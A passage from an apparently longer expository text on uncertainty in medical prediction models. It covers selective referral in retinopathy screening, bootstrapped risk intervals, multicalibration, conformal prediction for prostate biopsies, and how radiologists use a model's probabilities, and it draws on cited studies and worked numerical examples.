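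Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*. They trained networks on photographs from a public competition, then used dropout to measure uncertainty on 53,576 others. For detecting retinopathy of grade 2 or above, the AUC was 0.927 when the network answered every case, 0.947 when it answered 80% and 0.956 when it answered 70%. On Messidor, a collection the networks had never seen, answering only 70% of cases raised the AUC from 0.955 to 0.978. By referring 0–20% of the images, depending on the network and the task, the networks could exceed the British screening programme's minimum standard of detecting 85% of cases and clearing 80% of healthy patients.

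The choice of images to refer made medical sense. The most uncertain images tended to be near the boundary between "healthy" and "diseased". At one threshold, nearly 20% of referred images came from patients whose two eyes had different diagnoses, compared with about 8% of the images the network classified itself, although it processed only one eye at a time.

Ordinary softmax confidence did much worse. When the task was to detect even mild disease, referring up to about 30% of images by softmax confidence was less effective than referring them at random. Leibig and colleagues concluded that the repeated runs were necessary, but later results do not support such a general claim. In tests by Band and colleagues, the accuracy of an ordinary network without dropout runs rose from 88.6% to 95.9% when it referred half of the images from its own data source. The dropout network did better, at 97.4%.

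These curves usually count every error equally. In screening, a patient whose disease is missed can lose their sight, while a false alarm leads to another examination. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) therefore splits a network's model uncertainty by grade, so that doubt about a grade needing treatment can count differently from doubt between no disease and mild disease.

### When the photographs come from another country

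A clinic needs the confidence score most when its cameras and patients differ from those in the training data. Band and colleagues trained networks on photographs from EyePACS, an American collection, and tested them on APTOS, a collection from India with different equipment and noisier images. These are the results for the dropout network:

| Share referred | US photographs: AUC | US photographs: error rate | Indian photographs: AUC | Indian photographs: error rate |
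|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.914 | 9.1% | 0.940 | 13.2% |
| 50% | 0.953 | 2.6% | 0.874 | 11.9% |
| 70% | 0.974 | 1.9% | 0.653 | 11.8% |

In India, the network's confidence was no longer much help in identifying the images it was likely to misclassify. Specialists would have had to read 70% of the photographs to lower the error rate among the rest from 13.2% to 11.8%. The AUC among the remaining images fell sharply, probably because the network had confidently classified many of the sick patients in that group as healthy. Anyone who checked only the AUC before any images were referred would have approved the network, because that figure was higher in India than at home.

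A few methods still worked on the Indian photographs. One of them, which learns a range of values for each weight instead of a single value, reduced its error rate there from 15.9% to 7.3% at the same referral rate. But it had been among the weakest on photographs from the same source as its training data, with an AUC of 0.833, so a developer who chose by those results would not have picked it. Some kinds of unfamiliar photographs also caused fewer problems. Networks trained only on photographs up to grade 2 generally became more accurate on grades 3 and 4 as they referred more cases, perhaps because severe disease mostly looks like a stronger version of moderate disease.

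The latest studies have found the same weakness in newer systems. Mardhani started from RETFound, a large network pretrained on retinal images, and added a final layer designed to become less certain as an image moves away from the training data. On 366 photographs from APTOS, the source of its training data, the system referred 73 as doubtful and missed none of the patients needing referral among the rest. On 1,878 photographs from another collection, DDR, it missed 616 patients when it answered every case and 519 after referring 20% of the photographs. Referral therefore caught only 16% of the missed patients, when random referral would have caught about 20%. This is one preprint with a simplified version of the method, and the network had largely failed on DDR, with an AUC of 0.58. With a different final layer trained on DDR photographs, referring 20% reduced the number of missed patients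 from 129 to 72.

Lowering the decision threshold is an alternative to referring doubtful images. On DDR, Mardhani could reduce missed patients to zero this way, but the network then wrongly flagged 928 of the 1,034 people who did not need referral.

Hasan, Nayeem and Alghamdi (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction*, tested conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible grades built to contain the true one at a chosen rate. They set the rate to 90% using APTOS photographs, and it held approximately on other APTOS photographs. On the Messidor-2 collection, the sets contained the true grade only 63% of the time, or 68% with a version that always returns neighbouring grades. On an Indian collection, with a 95% target, one network using that version produced sets that contained the true grade in 94.5%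 of severe cases, compared with 75% for a standard method. But that network's sets included about three of the five grades on average, which leaves much of the decision to the doctor.

### Why confidence stays high on unfamiliar images

A network learns a boundary between two answers, and its confidence depends mainly on how far an image lies from that boundary, which does not directly measure how far the image lies from the training data. Suppose a simple model scores a photograph by its red area, with z₁ = 2 × area − 4 for disease and z₀ = 0 for no disease. The areas in the training photographs ranged from 0 to 4, so the highest training score was 4, a 98.2% probability of disease. A new camera with a red tint produces an area of 10 for a healthy eye. The score is 16, and the model gives a probability of disease above 99.9999%. Temperature scaling with T = 2 lowers it only to 99.97%.

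Deep networks have more complicated boundaries but a similar problem. Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that a common type of network can assign nearly 100% confidence to its answer on inputs far from its training data.

Repeated runs and ensembles help only if the runs disagree. The runs all learned from the same photographs, so they may all associate redness with disease or rely on the same shortcut. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019) compared many methods on increasingly distorted images. Calibration worsened for all of them, and a temperature chosen on undistorted images did little to prevent this. Ensembles generally performed best.

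Leibig and colleagues gave their retinopathy networks, which could only classify images as "healthy" or "diseased", 49,101 everyday photographs of objects and animals. The networks' uncertainty was higher on average for these photographs than for retinas, but the ranges overlapped, so no threshold could cleanly remove the irrelevant pictures. A separate network trained on what retinal images normally look like distinguished them more clearly, but it rated the Messidor retinas as only slightly unusual. Such a check can keep irrelevant photographs out of a screening programme, but may miss retinal images taken with a new camera.

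### What a refusal costs a clinic

Performance curves for selective prediction exclude the referred images, so they don't show the burden of referral. Beede and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, studied what happened to the patients. Their team at Google observed 11 clinics in Thailand where nurses photographed patients' eyes and a Google network graded the images. The system rejected any photograph that did not meet its quality standard, a cruder rule than a confidence threshold but one with the same effect on the patient.

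In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%. Many of the clinics had no room that staff could darken properly, which made the photographs worse. If rejections were independent between a patient's two eyes, about 38% of patients would have at least one rejected photograph. The real figure was probably lower, because cataracts or a bright room tend to spoil both photographs.

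Under the study's original rules, a patient with an ungradable image had to see a specialist elsewhere, even if the eye showed no sign of disease. For some patients this meant a long journey and a day without pay. Nurses spent time retaking photographs, and some found the rejections frustrating because they could read a slightly blurred image themselves.

Whether a photograph is gradable also depends on the reader and the task. In the study by Korot and colleagues, retina specialists judged about a third of the photographs unfit for grading. The network still identified the patient's sex correctly in 77% of 714 rejected images, compared with 86.5% of gradable ones. It might still have missed early retinopathy in the rejected images, because blur can hide the tiny bulges in blood vessels that are among the disease's first signs.

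The Google team later changed the rules in Thailand so that an eye specialist reviewed rejected photographs alongside the patient's records before anyone decided whether the patient had to travel.

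## Brain injury and prostate cancer: how sure a model can be about one patient

A retina specialist can check a network's answer by examining the eye, but nobody can immediately check a model's prediction of whether a patient will be dead or disabled in six months. A doctor therefore needs another way to judge how far to trust the prediction.

CRASH is an online tool that predicts outcomes for people admitted to hospital with a traumatic brain injury. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, show its output for a hypothetical 54-year-old. The tool estimates a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with a 95% interval of 47.7% to 69.3%. Most medical models give only a single risk estimate, without an interval.

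The interval measures model uncertainty, which here means uncertainty about the 59% estimate. CRASH was fitted to a limited number of patients, and another sample of the same size would have given its inputs slightly different weights. The interval does not include outcome uncertainty, which would remain even if 59% were exactly right.

Band and colleagues used entropy to separate these two kinds of uncertainty in retinal networks, and a similar formula uses variance. Let p be the patient's risk, which varies from one possible model to another, and p̄ its average:

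p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

The total variance is the sum of outcome uncertainty and model uncertainty. For the CRASH patient, the total is about 0.59 × 0.41 = 0.242. The interval implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.055, so model uncertainty contributes a variance of about 0.003, or just over 1% of the total. More data could remove that 1%, but the doctor would still be almost as unsure what will happen to this patient.

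### Refitting a model on resampled patients

CRASH is a logistic regression, so statisticians can calculate its interval from the estimated errors in its weights. Bootstrapping is a more general method that also works for random forests and neural networks:

1. Take the n patients used to build the model and draw n of them at random, putting each one back after drawing. Some patients will appear several times and others not at all.
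2. Build a new model from this sample, repeating every step of the original work, including the choice of inputs.
3. Use the new model to calculate the risk for the patient in question.
4. Do this 1,000 times, sort the 1,000 risks and discard the lowest 25 and the highest 25. The range of the rest is the 95% interval.

A predicted risk is more certain when it is based on more patients. Suppose a simple model predicts a patient's risk as the share of similar patients who had the outcome. If 10 of 20 did, the prediction is 50%, but resampling those 20 patients gives shares mostly between 30% and 70%. If 1,000 of 2,000 did, the prediction is still 50%, but the range is about 48% to 52%.

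Real models have several weights to estimate, which makes small samples more dangerous. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, simulated people whose risk depended on one input, and added ten noise inputs. They drew 1,000 separate samples of 100 people and built a model from each. For one person whose true risk was about 50%, the 1,000 models gave estimates from 14% to 85%. In small samples, a noise input can look useful by chance, or the real input can get far too much weight, and either can push a person's estimate towards 0% or 100%. With samples of 50 or 100, the estimates for most of the people they plotted spanned almost the whole range from 0% to 100%.

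The usual minimum sample size for this task was 385, which is enough to estimate the average risk to within five percentage points. At that size, the models' calibration was fairly stable, but their estimates for individuals varied widely. Even with a sample of 5,000, someone with a true risk of 50% could get an estimate about ten points too high or too low.

The same effect appears in data from real patients. Riley and colleagues built two models to predict death within 30 days of a heart attack, one from 40,830 patients and one from 500 of them. For one patient, the model built from 500 patients gave a risk of 24% with an interval of about 8% to 58%, which is too wide to guide treatment.

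Developers can reduce this instability by averaging the predictions of many refitted models, a technique called bagging, but the result is harder to interpret than a single model. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) aims to make predictions more stable while keeping the model interpretable.

### A biopsy decision that averaging reverses

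Riley and colleagues also describe a man who would choose a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 5% or more. A logistic regression puts his risk at 5.1%, so he should have the biopsy. But when the researchers bootstrapped the model, his estimated risks had a mean of 4.7% and a median of 4.3%, both below his threshold for having one.

Suppose ten refits of the model gave him risks of 2.5%, 3.0%, 3.5%, 3.9%, 4.2%, 4.4%, 4.8%, 5.5%, 6.6% and 8.6%. Their mean is 4.7% and their median is 4.3%, which matches both figures. The original model is one more fit, and it happened to give 5.1%.

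The average is the right figure to use because of what the threshold means. A 5% threshold makes finding one cancer worth 19 needless biopsies. With the cost of a needless biopsy as the unit, his expected gain from a biopsy is

19p − (1 − p) = 20p − 1

At a risk of 5.1% the gain is +0.02, and at 4.7% it is −0.06. The gain is linear in the risk p, so averaging it over all the refits gives the same answer as calculating it from the average risk. Once he has the average risk, the width of the interval doesn't affect the choice between biopsy and no biopsy.

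Despite the reversal, this man's two options are also almost equally good, because the expected loss from having the biopsy anyway is 6% of the harm of one needless biopsy. Riley and colleagues expect such reversals mostly in people close to their threshold whose estimates are heavily skewed.

The width is more useful for deciding whether to choose now or get more information first. Three of the ten invented refits put the man above 5%, so a doctor might reasonably want another test before choosing. Age can matter too. Riley and colleagues imagine an estimate of 0.5% with an interval of 0.1% to 10%. A man of 85 with several other illnesses might find that reassuring, while a healthy man of 40 might worry about the 10% and ask for more information.

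### Whether patients should see the interval

Some statisticians think doctors should not share these intervals with patients. A doctor who explains a 30% risk of death within five years will usually say that, of 100 people like the patient, about 30 will die and 70 will live. That already expresses uncertainty, and many patients struggle with it. An interval around the 30% adds a second kind of uncertainty, which could make patients more anxious and less willing to trust their doctors. An international group that sets standards for patient decision aids advises caution for these reasons. The CRASH calculation also gives the critics some support, since the interval accounts for so little of the patient's uncertainty.

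Riley and colleagues accept much of this and do not want doctors to show every patient an interval. They insist that developers always calculate the uncertainty and make it available, so that a doctor can answer a patient who asks how sure the estimate is. Reviewers and regulators need it too, because they can see from an interval of 8% to 58% that a model is weak, which they could not see from a single figure. Measuring uncertainty can also show which patients a model serves badly. For example, a model that predicts emergency care after chemotherapy gave less certain estimates for Black patients than for other ethnic groups.

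The patient groups that Riley and colleagues consulted generally wanted to know how uncertain a prediction was. A member of a group for Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, remembered a consultant giving a "70% chance of survival" and thought an interval around that figure might have changed the treatment. People who join such groups may want more information than most patients, so this is limited evidence about patients in general.

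### What the interval leaves out

Bootstrapping repeats one team's method on one set of records, so it cannot show what would have happened if the team had chosen another method, measured the inputs differently or worked at another hospital.

Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, measured all of these for ovarian tumours. They used 59,400 models to estimate the risk of cancer for each of 100 patients from a hospital in Leuven. The models covered 594 combinations of 33 modelling choices, six ways of handling the data and three hospitals, with 100 random training samples for each combination. The researchers then repeated this with larger training sets of artificial patients generated from the real ones.

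| Source of variation | Training patients | Average 95% range for one patient | Models that disagree with the majority at a 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample only | 400 | 22 points | 6% |
| Sample only | 10,000 | 4 points | 1% |
| Sample, method, data and hospital | 10,000 | 39 points | 11% |

More data almost eliminated the first kind of variation but had little effect on the others. With all sources included, 12% of models disagreed with the majority when trained on 400 patients, and 11% when trained on 10,000. One patient's estimates covered nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. The average AUC was still 0.92 to 0.93, so checking performance across all patients would not have revealed this variation.

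Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues at Utrecht found similar disagreement in a simpler setting. For *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* (2026), they built five models from the same six inputs, using the records of 6,087 patients with a suspected blood clot in the leg. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.81 to 0.84, but their risk estimates for one patient were 0%, 1.1%, 1.2%, 2.8% and 10%. Doctors use a 2% threshold to rule out a clot, so three of the estimates would have ruled one out and two would not.

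Some of this disagreement came from poor calibration, which a hospital can detect and repair. The random forest generally overestimated risk and the support vector machine underestimated it. But two versions of logistic regression with the same AUC of 0.84 also differed at the 2% threshold. The ordinary version correctly ruled out a clot in 31% of the patients without one. The penalised version, which was like the first Epic sepsis model, estimated every patient's risk at above 2% and so ruled out nobody.

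Barreñada and colleagues still consider such a model justified if using it leads to better results across all patients, even when another model of equal benefit would advise some of those patients differently. They want doctors to treat the estimate as one input to a conversation. Better overall results are a reasonable defence of the hospital's policy, but they give a patient near the threshold no reason to prefer this model's advice to the other's.

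### A 20% risk for whom?

A model that gives 200 patients a risk of 20% is calibrated for them if 40 have the outcome. But half of them may have a risk of 5% and the other half 35%, which averages 20%. If doctors treat everyone with a predicted risk above 10%, they will treat all 200, including 100 whose risk is only half the threshold. Bootstrapping would not reveal the problem, because with enough records every refit would give about 20% and the interval would be very narrow.

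If a blood test separates the two halves, a model that includes it can give each half the right risk. Some of the apparent outcome uncertainty therefore came from not knowing the blood test result. Another test might divide the 5% group again.

A person's estimated risk depends on which group she is compared with, which philosophers call the reference class problem. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) illustrates it with an insurer that wants to know the risk that a woman called Alice will die within a year. Alice will either die that year or not, so the insurer can only estimate her risk by counting deaths among people like her. It could choose women of her age, or women of her age with high blood pressure, or also take account of her weight, job and vaccinations. Each group has a different death rate, and the data do not show which rate is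 Alice's. If the insurer uses every known fact about her, she is the only person left in the group.

The data may not show whether chance is involved. Roth and colleagues compare a world in which every day has a 50% chance of rain with one in which God chose the rainy days at random before time began. The weather records would look the same in both worlds.

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) treats probabilities as things people construct with models, and argues that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". On this view, Alice has no single true probability that the insurer could get wrong. That may settle the philosophical question, but a developer still has to choose which facts about her to include in the model, and that choice can change her treatment.

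The problem also weakens a common argument about fairness, that if a score is calibrated separately for men and women, a 20% risk means the same for a man as for a woman. Hu (2024) objects in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* that every person belongs to many other groups, and the score may be badly calibrated in some of them. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated in every group. For example, the 40 of the 200 patients who will have the outcome are also a group, and their observed rate is 100%.

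### Calibration in many groups at once

Nobody can identify those 40 patients in advance, so no model could be expected to treat them differently. Groups that a hospital can identify from its records are another matter. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced multicalibration, which requires a model to be calibrated within every group on a long list at the same time. For each group, and for each band of predictions such as 10% to 20%, it requires

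|average outcome − average prediction| ≤ α

where α is a small tolerance. The algorithm searches for a group and band that break this rule, shifts those predictions by the size of the gap and searches again. If the blood test is in the records of the 200 patients, the algorithm finds that the 100 with a positive result have an average prediction of 20% and an observed rate of 35%. It raises their predictions by 15 points and later lowers the others by 15. Real groups overlap, so one correction can upset another. But every correction reduces the model's squared error, which cannot go on falling forever, so the process ends.

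Small groups limit the method because their observed rates may be due to chance. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* applied the method with a tolerance of one percentage point and ignored any group with less than 0.1% of the sample.

Multicalibration has also been useful for a purpose its inventors did not have in mind. *Developing a COVID-19 mortality risk prediction model* describes a team that had no individual records of COVID-19 patients, so it used multicalibration to adjust an existing model to match published death rates for each age and sex. The team had planned to do the same for other illnesses but did not trust the published figures. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, a 2026 review, describes a larger project that recalibrated a heart risk score and a fracture risk score, each on more than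 a million people. The researchers defined groups of at least 5,000 people by combinations of age, sex, ethnicity, social and economic status and immigration history. They tested the recalibrated scores on new patients from the same population but not on other populations.

Multicalibration does not give each patient a unique risk, because two models can pass every check on the list and still disagree about many individuals. Roth and colleagues show how to use that disagreement to correct the models. Suppose one model gives 1,000 patients a risk of 10% and another gives the same patients 30%. If 280 of them (28%) have the outcome, the first model is clearly wrong about this group, and raising its predictions by 18 percentage points improves it. No observed rate could have matched both models. Repeating this process brings the two models' predictions close together for all but a small share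 of patients, and Roth and colleagues prove that it takes a limited number of steps.

They imagine a man called Kasey in the remaining 1%. The proof does not reassure him, but a hospital with few such patients can send each of them to a panel of experts.

The result is compatible with the wide disagreement among the ovarian models, because it assumes that both sides accept the same data, while Barreñada and colleagues deliberately varied the hospitals and measurements. It also allows the final model to differ in kind from the original two, so a hospital that started with two readable models could end up with a patchwork of corrections that is much harder to read.

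### Conformal prediction with ten scores

Conformal prediction, which Hasan and colleagues used to grade retinal photographs, produces sets of possible answers, with a proof of how often those sets will contain the right one. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes the common "split" version, which needs some cases that the model was not trained on.

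Suppose a model classifies prostate biopsies as benign or cancer, and a hospital has ten extra biopsies with known diagnoses. For each one it calculates a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis. A high score means that the model did badly. These are ten invented scores in order:

0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.35, 0.60, 0.85

The hospital chooses a coverage, say 80%, and multiplies it by the number of scores plus one. This gives 0.8 × 11 = 8.8, which rounds up to 9, so the cut-off is the ninth score, 0.60. For each new biopsy, the set includes every diagnosis with a score of 0.60 or lower, which means a probability of at least 40%.

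The table applies this to three new biopsies with cancer probabilities of 95%, 55% and 30%:

| Coverage | Cut-off | Lowest probability included | 95% cancer | 55% cancer | 30% cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7th score, 0.22 | 78% | Cancer | Neither | Neither |
| 80% | 9th score, 0.60 | 40% | Cancer | Both | Benign |
| 90% | 10th score, 0.85 | 15% | Cancer | Both | Both |
| 95% | 11th score, which does not exist | 0% | Both | Both | Both |

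If the set contains one diagnosis, that diagnosis is the answer, and if it contains both or neither, the case goes to a pathologist. A higher coverage target produces larger sets. Ten calibration scores are too few to support a target of 95%, so the method has to include both diagnoses in every set.

If the new biopsy comes from the same source as the ten old ones, its score is equally likely to have any of the 11 ranks among the 11 scores. The chance that it is among the lowest nine is therefore 9/11, or 82%, which meets the 80% target. This guarantee does not depend on how accurate the model is, but most of a useless model's sets will contain both diagnoses.

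### Prostate biopsies in Stockholm

In *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) tested the method on biopsies from a Swedish screening trial. They trained a system of deep networks on 6,951 biopsies and used another 837 to set a separate cut-off for each diagnosis. They chose a confidence level of 99.9% and tested the system on 794 biopsies from other men, processed in the same laboratory with the same scanners.

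Without conformal prediction, the system made 14 errors, ten of which were missed cancers. With it, the system made one error, a missed cancer. It gave a single correct answer for 618 biopsies (78%) and flagged 175 (22%) for a pathologist.

With only two diagnoses and a score of 1 minus the probability, conformal prediction amounts to selective prediction with two thresholds on the network's output. It adds a principled way to choose those thresholds. The study did not test whether referring the least confident 22% by an ordinary rule would have caught as many errors.

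The 99.9% target is better understood as a strict setting than as a guaranteed error rate. By the rank formula, it needs at least 999 calibration cases, and a separate guarantee for each diagnosis needs that many of each. The researchers had 471 benign biopsies and 366 with cancer. The calculation they describe uses the share of calibration cases with more extreme scores and can still exclude a diagnosis when there are too few cases to guarantee the error rate.

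Grading the cancers from 1 to 5 was much harder. The system alone gave the wrong grade to 33% of the 354 cancers. At 80% confidence, the sets missed the recorded grade in 18% of cases, but 43% of the sets contained more than one grade and only 37% contained the recorded grade alone. Grading is difficult partly because pathologists disagree with one another. On 87 biopsies that 23 specialists had graded independently, the 80% sets included 83% of the specialists' grades.

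Olsson and colleagues also trained a version of the system on images from one scanner and tested it on 449 slides from another. The error rate exceeded the guaranteed rate at every confidence level. The guarantee also failed on slides from two other laboratories. A statistical test needed only about 49 biopsies to detect the change of scanner, and 10 and 12 to detect the new laboratories. A hospital could run such a test before relying on the system, but it would not identify which patients' results were unreliable.

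The method did better on rare tissue. On 179 biopsies of unusual cancers and of benign tissue that looks like cancer, the system alone made 44 errors (25%). With conformal prediction it made three, but it flagged 143 biopsies (80%) and did not give a single correct answer for any of the benign look-alikes. Flagging so many biopsies is safe, but it leaves pathologists with most of the work on them.

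### What the guarantee covers

Coverage is an average over patients, so it can be high overall but low for a particular group. Barber and colleagues imagine a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, and whose ranges are right 95% of the time. The ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25 if they were right often enough for everyone else. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) gives a similar example for skin images. If 95% of patients are white and 5% are Black, coverage of 92% for white patients and 62% for Black patients still averages just over 90%. Coverage can also be low for melanoma, because it is much rarer than harmless moles.

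A patient would prefer a guarantee for people exactly like them, but Barber and colleagues explain that this is impossible without further assumptions. When inputs such as age or a blood level vary continuously, the hospital has probably never seen another patient with exactly the same values. Unless it assumes that similar patients have similar outcomes, it cannot rule out that this patient is a complete exception, so the only safe range is infinitely wide.

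A weaker guarantee is 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A hospital could meet it by aiming for 99.5% coverage overall. Even if the 0.5% of patients outside their ranges all belonged to one such group, they would make up at most 5% of it. But the ranges would be very wide, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do much better for all possible groups. Hospitals can get useful guarantees for a short list of groups chosen in advance, as Olsson and colleagues tried to do for each diagnosis, but each group needs its own calibration cases.

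The number of calibration cases matters more than the proof implies. The guarantee is an average over all the calibration samples a hospital might have drawn, but a hospital usually draws one and keeps it. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, tested this on images of colon tissue with a 90% coverage target. With ten calibration images, 19% of the samples gave coverage below 85%. With 200 images, the problem disappeared.

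The ten-score example shows where the 19% comes from. For 90% coverage, the cut-off is the highest of the ten scores. Coverage falls below 85% if all ten calibration cases come from the 85% of cases with the lowest scores, and the chance of that is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%.

Coverage can fall much further when a model is used at a different hospital. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, the kidney disease study that compared five models with perfect AUCs, also set them a 90% conformal target. The random forest's prediction sets contained the right answer for 97% of patients in the original data and about 21% in a small sample from another hospital. Coverage for the other four models fell by between 57 and 74 percentage points. The conformal guarantee depends on new patients resembling the calibration patients, and those from the second hospital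 did not.

*Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* (2026) applies conformal prediction to a table of patient data and notes that such uses are still rare. One reason may be that outcomes are uncertain. A biopsy already contains cancer or does not, and a good model can often classify it correctly. But the 54-year-old with a brain injury has a 59% risk of a bad outcome and a 41% chance of a better one, so a conformal set with 90% coverage would probably include both.

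## Chest X-rays and breast screening: what doctors do with a model's confidence

A hospital can show a model's confidence score to the doctor who makes the diagnosis, or use it to decide which scans a doctor reads and how many doctors read them. Experiments with chest X-rays have tested the first use, and a Swedish trial of breast screening has tested a procedure based mainly on the second.

### Showing radiologists a model's probabilities

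In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. For some readings, they also saw the output of CheXpert, a deep network trained on about 224,000 X-rays that gives a probability for each of several abnormalities. CheXpert uses only the image, but radiologists usually also have the patient's history, which can change the diagnosis. A white patch on the lung may be pus from pneumonia, but if the patient has no cough, it could be blood, and cancer becomes more likely.

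The experiment had four conditions: the X-ray alone, the X-ray with CheXpert's probabilities, the X-ray with the patient's history, and all three together. The radiologists gave their own probability for each abnormality and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Most of them saw each patient once. Another 33, in Vietnam, read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between sessions so they would forget the model's probabilities. A third group of 35 read 50 patients first without the model and then with it. These repeat readings show how a radiologist's assessment of the same patient changed.

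Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of five experienced chest radiologists in New York. The radiologists assessed every patient, and the researchers counted an abnormality as present if the average of the radiologists' probabilities was above 50%.

By that standard the model was good. Its AUC of 0.85 was higher than that of 78% of the radiologists, and a perfect combination of the model and a radiologist would have reached 0.88. When the radiologists could see the model's probabilities, their estimates moved 18% closer to them. But their average error did not fall significantly, and they took 4% longer. Seeing the patient's history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

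### Two errors in combining opinions

The flat average hides gains and losses. The model's probabilities helped when it was confident that an abnormality was absent. When its probability was somewhere in the middle, radiologists did worse with it than without it. That should not happen to an ideal reasoner, who would give a weak piece of evidence little weight. To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula to the repeat readings:

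ln(reported odds) = b × (evidence from the model) + d × ln(own odds)

The evidence from the model is the logarithm of how many times as common such an output is among patients with the abnormality as among patients without it. An ideal reasoner would give a weight of 1 to both the model's evidence (b) and their own opinion (d). Agarwal and colleagues define automation bias as giving the model more weight than one's own opinion (b > d), and automation neglect as the reverse. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so on average these radiologists neglected the model.

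They also mistakenly treated the model's opinion as independent of their own. Both opinions came from the same X-ray, so they were not two independent pieces of evidence.

Here is an invented case. Suppose 10% of patients have an abnormality, a radiologist puts this patient's probability at 20%, and a calibrated model says 40%. Judged in isolation, an output of 40% multiplies the odds by 6. With the estimated weights, the radiologist's new log odds are

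0.26 × ln 6 + 0.88 × ln(0.2 / 0.8) = 0.47 − 1.22 = −0.75

which is a probability of 32%. If the model's evidence were entirely new, the right answer would be 60%, so the radiologist has moved too little. But the shadow that made the radiologist suspicious probably raised the model's output too. The model might typically give 50% to patients whom this radiologist puts at 20%. In that case 40% is a mildly reassuring result, and the radiologist should have gone below 20% instead of up to 32%.

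In 22.5% of the repeat readings, the evidence pointed in opposite directions depending on whether the radiologist treated it as independent or allowed for the overlap. The average error in these readings, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.042 when radiologists saw the model's output. In another 25%, where the theory predicts a clear benefit, the error fell by 0.095. In the rest, it rose by 0.032. The three effects almost exactly cancel when weighted by their shares of the readings.

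Of the radiologists, 48% did better with the model, and neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which ones would. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 replication by Daniel Martin in which the radiologists who judged their own accuracy most realistically gained the most, so the doctor's calibration seems to matter as well as the model's.

### Dividing the cases instead

If doctors combine their own opinion with the model's badly, a hospital could stop asking them to. Agarwal and colleagues worked out the best policy for using the model's probability to assign each case to the model alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who can see the model's output. The policy minimises the cost of wrong decisions plus about $10 per patient for a radiologist's time.

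For one common abnormality, the model should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, but most misses surely cost far more. As the assumed cost rises, radiologists should handle more cases, up to 51%, and read most of those without seeing the model's output. The paper concludes that radiologists should work "next to as opposed to with AI".

The advice depends on radiologists making these errors. An ideal reasoner with access to the model would be the best choice for most of the difficult cases, so training radiologists to allow for the overlap could reverse the conclusion. The participants saw 50 example cases with the model's output before they started, but they did not get the months of feedback they might get in a hospital. CheXpert dates from 2019, and the analysis treats one abnormality at a time. Radiologists who know that a model has already taken the easy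 cases may also read the remaining ones differently.

### Whether heat maps expose a biased model

Some developers hope that doctors will use a model better if they can see the reasons for its output. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomised study in JAMA. They gave 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants short descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

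Without a model, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points if it came with a heat map of the X-ray. Deliberately biased models, such as one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, reduced the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points.

The heat maps barely helped, even though they highlighted parts of the image that had nothing to do with the disease and so should have exposed the bias. Clinicians who saw them still lost 9.1 points, about two points less than the group without heat maps, and that difference was small enough to be due to chance.

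This result is compatible with the radiologists' neglect of CheXpert, because a person who gives a model only a quarter of the weight it deserves will still move in the wrong direction when it is wrong. Many writers use "automation bias" more loosely to mean following a machine into an error, which a doctor can do without trusting the machine more than themselves. The participants also differed, since Jabbour's clinicians were mostly generalists, who may rely more on help with an X-ray than a radiologist would.

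### The dispute over "false hope"

Two years earlier, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam had predicted this kind of failure in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). They accept that explanations can be useful in the aggregate, for instance when developers look for patterns in a model's behaviour, but they object to using an explanation to decide whether to trust a single prediction. A heat map shows only which parts of the image influenced the prediction, and doctors assume that the model used the features they would have looked for there. Ghassemi and colleagues would rather rely on thorough testing of the model.

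In *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2022) reply that this objection applies mainly to images. Unlike pixels, each item in a health record has a meaning. If an explanation lists a patient's body mass index and blood glucose as the main reasons for a prediction, a doctor can judge whether that makes sense and compare it with other test results.

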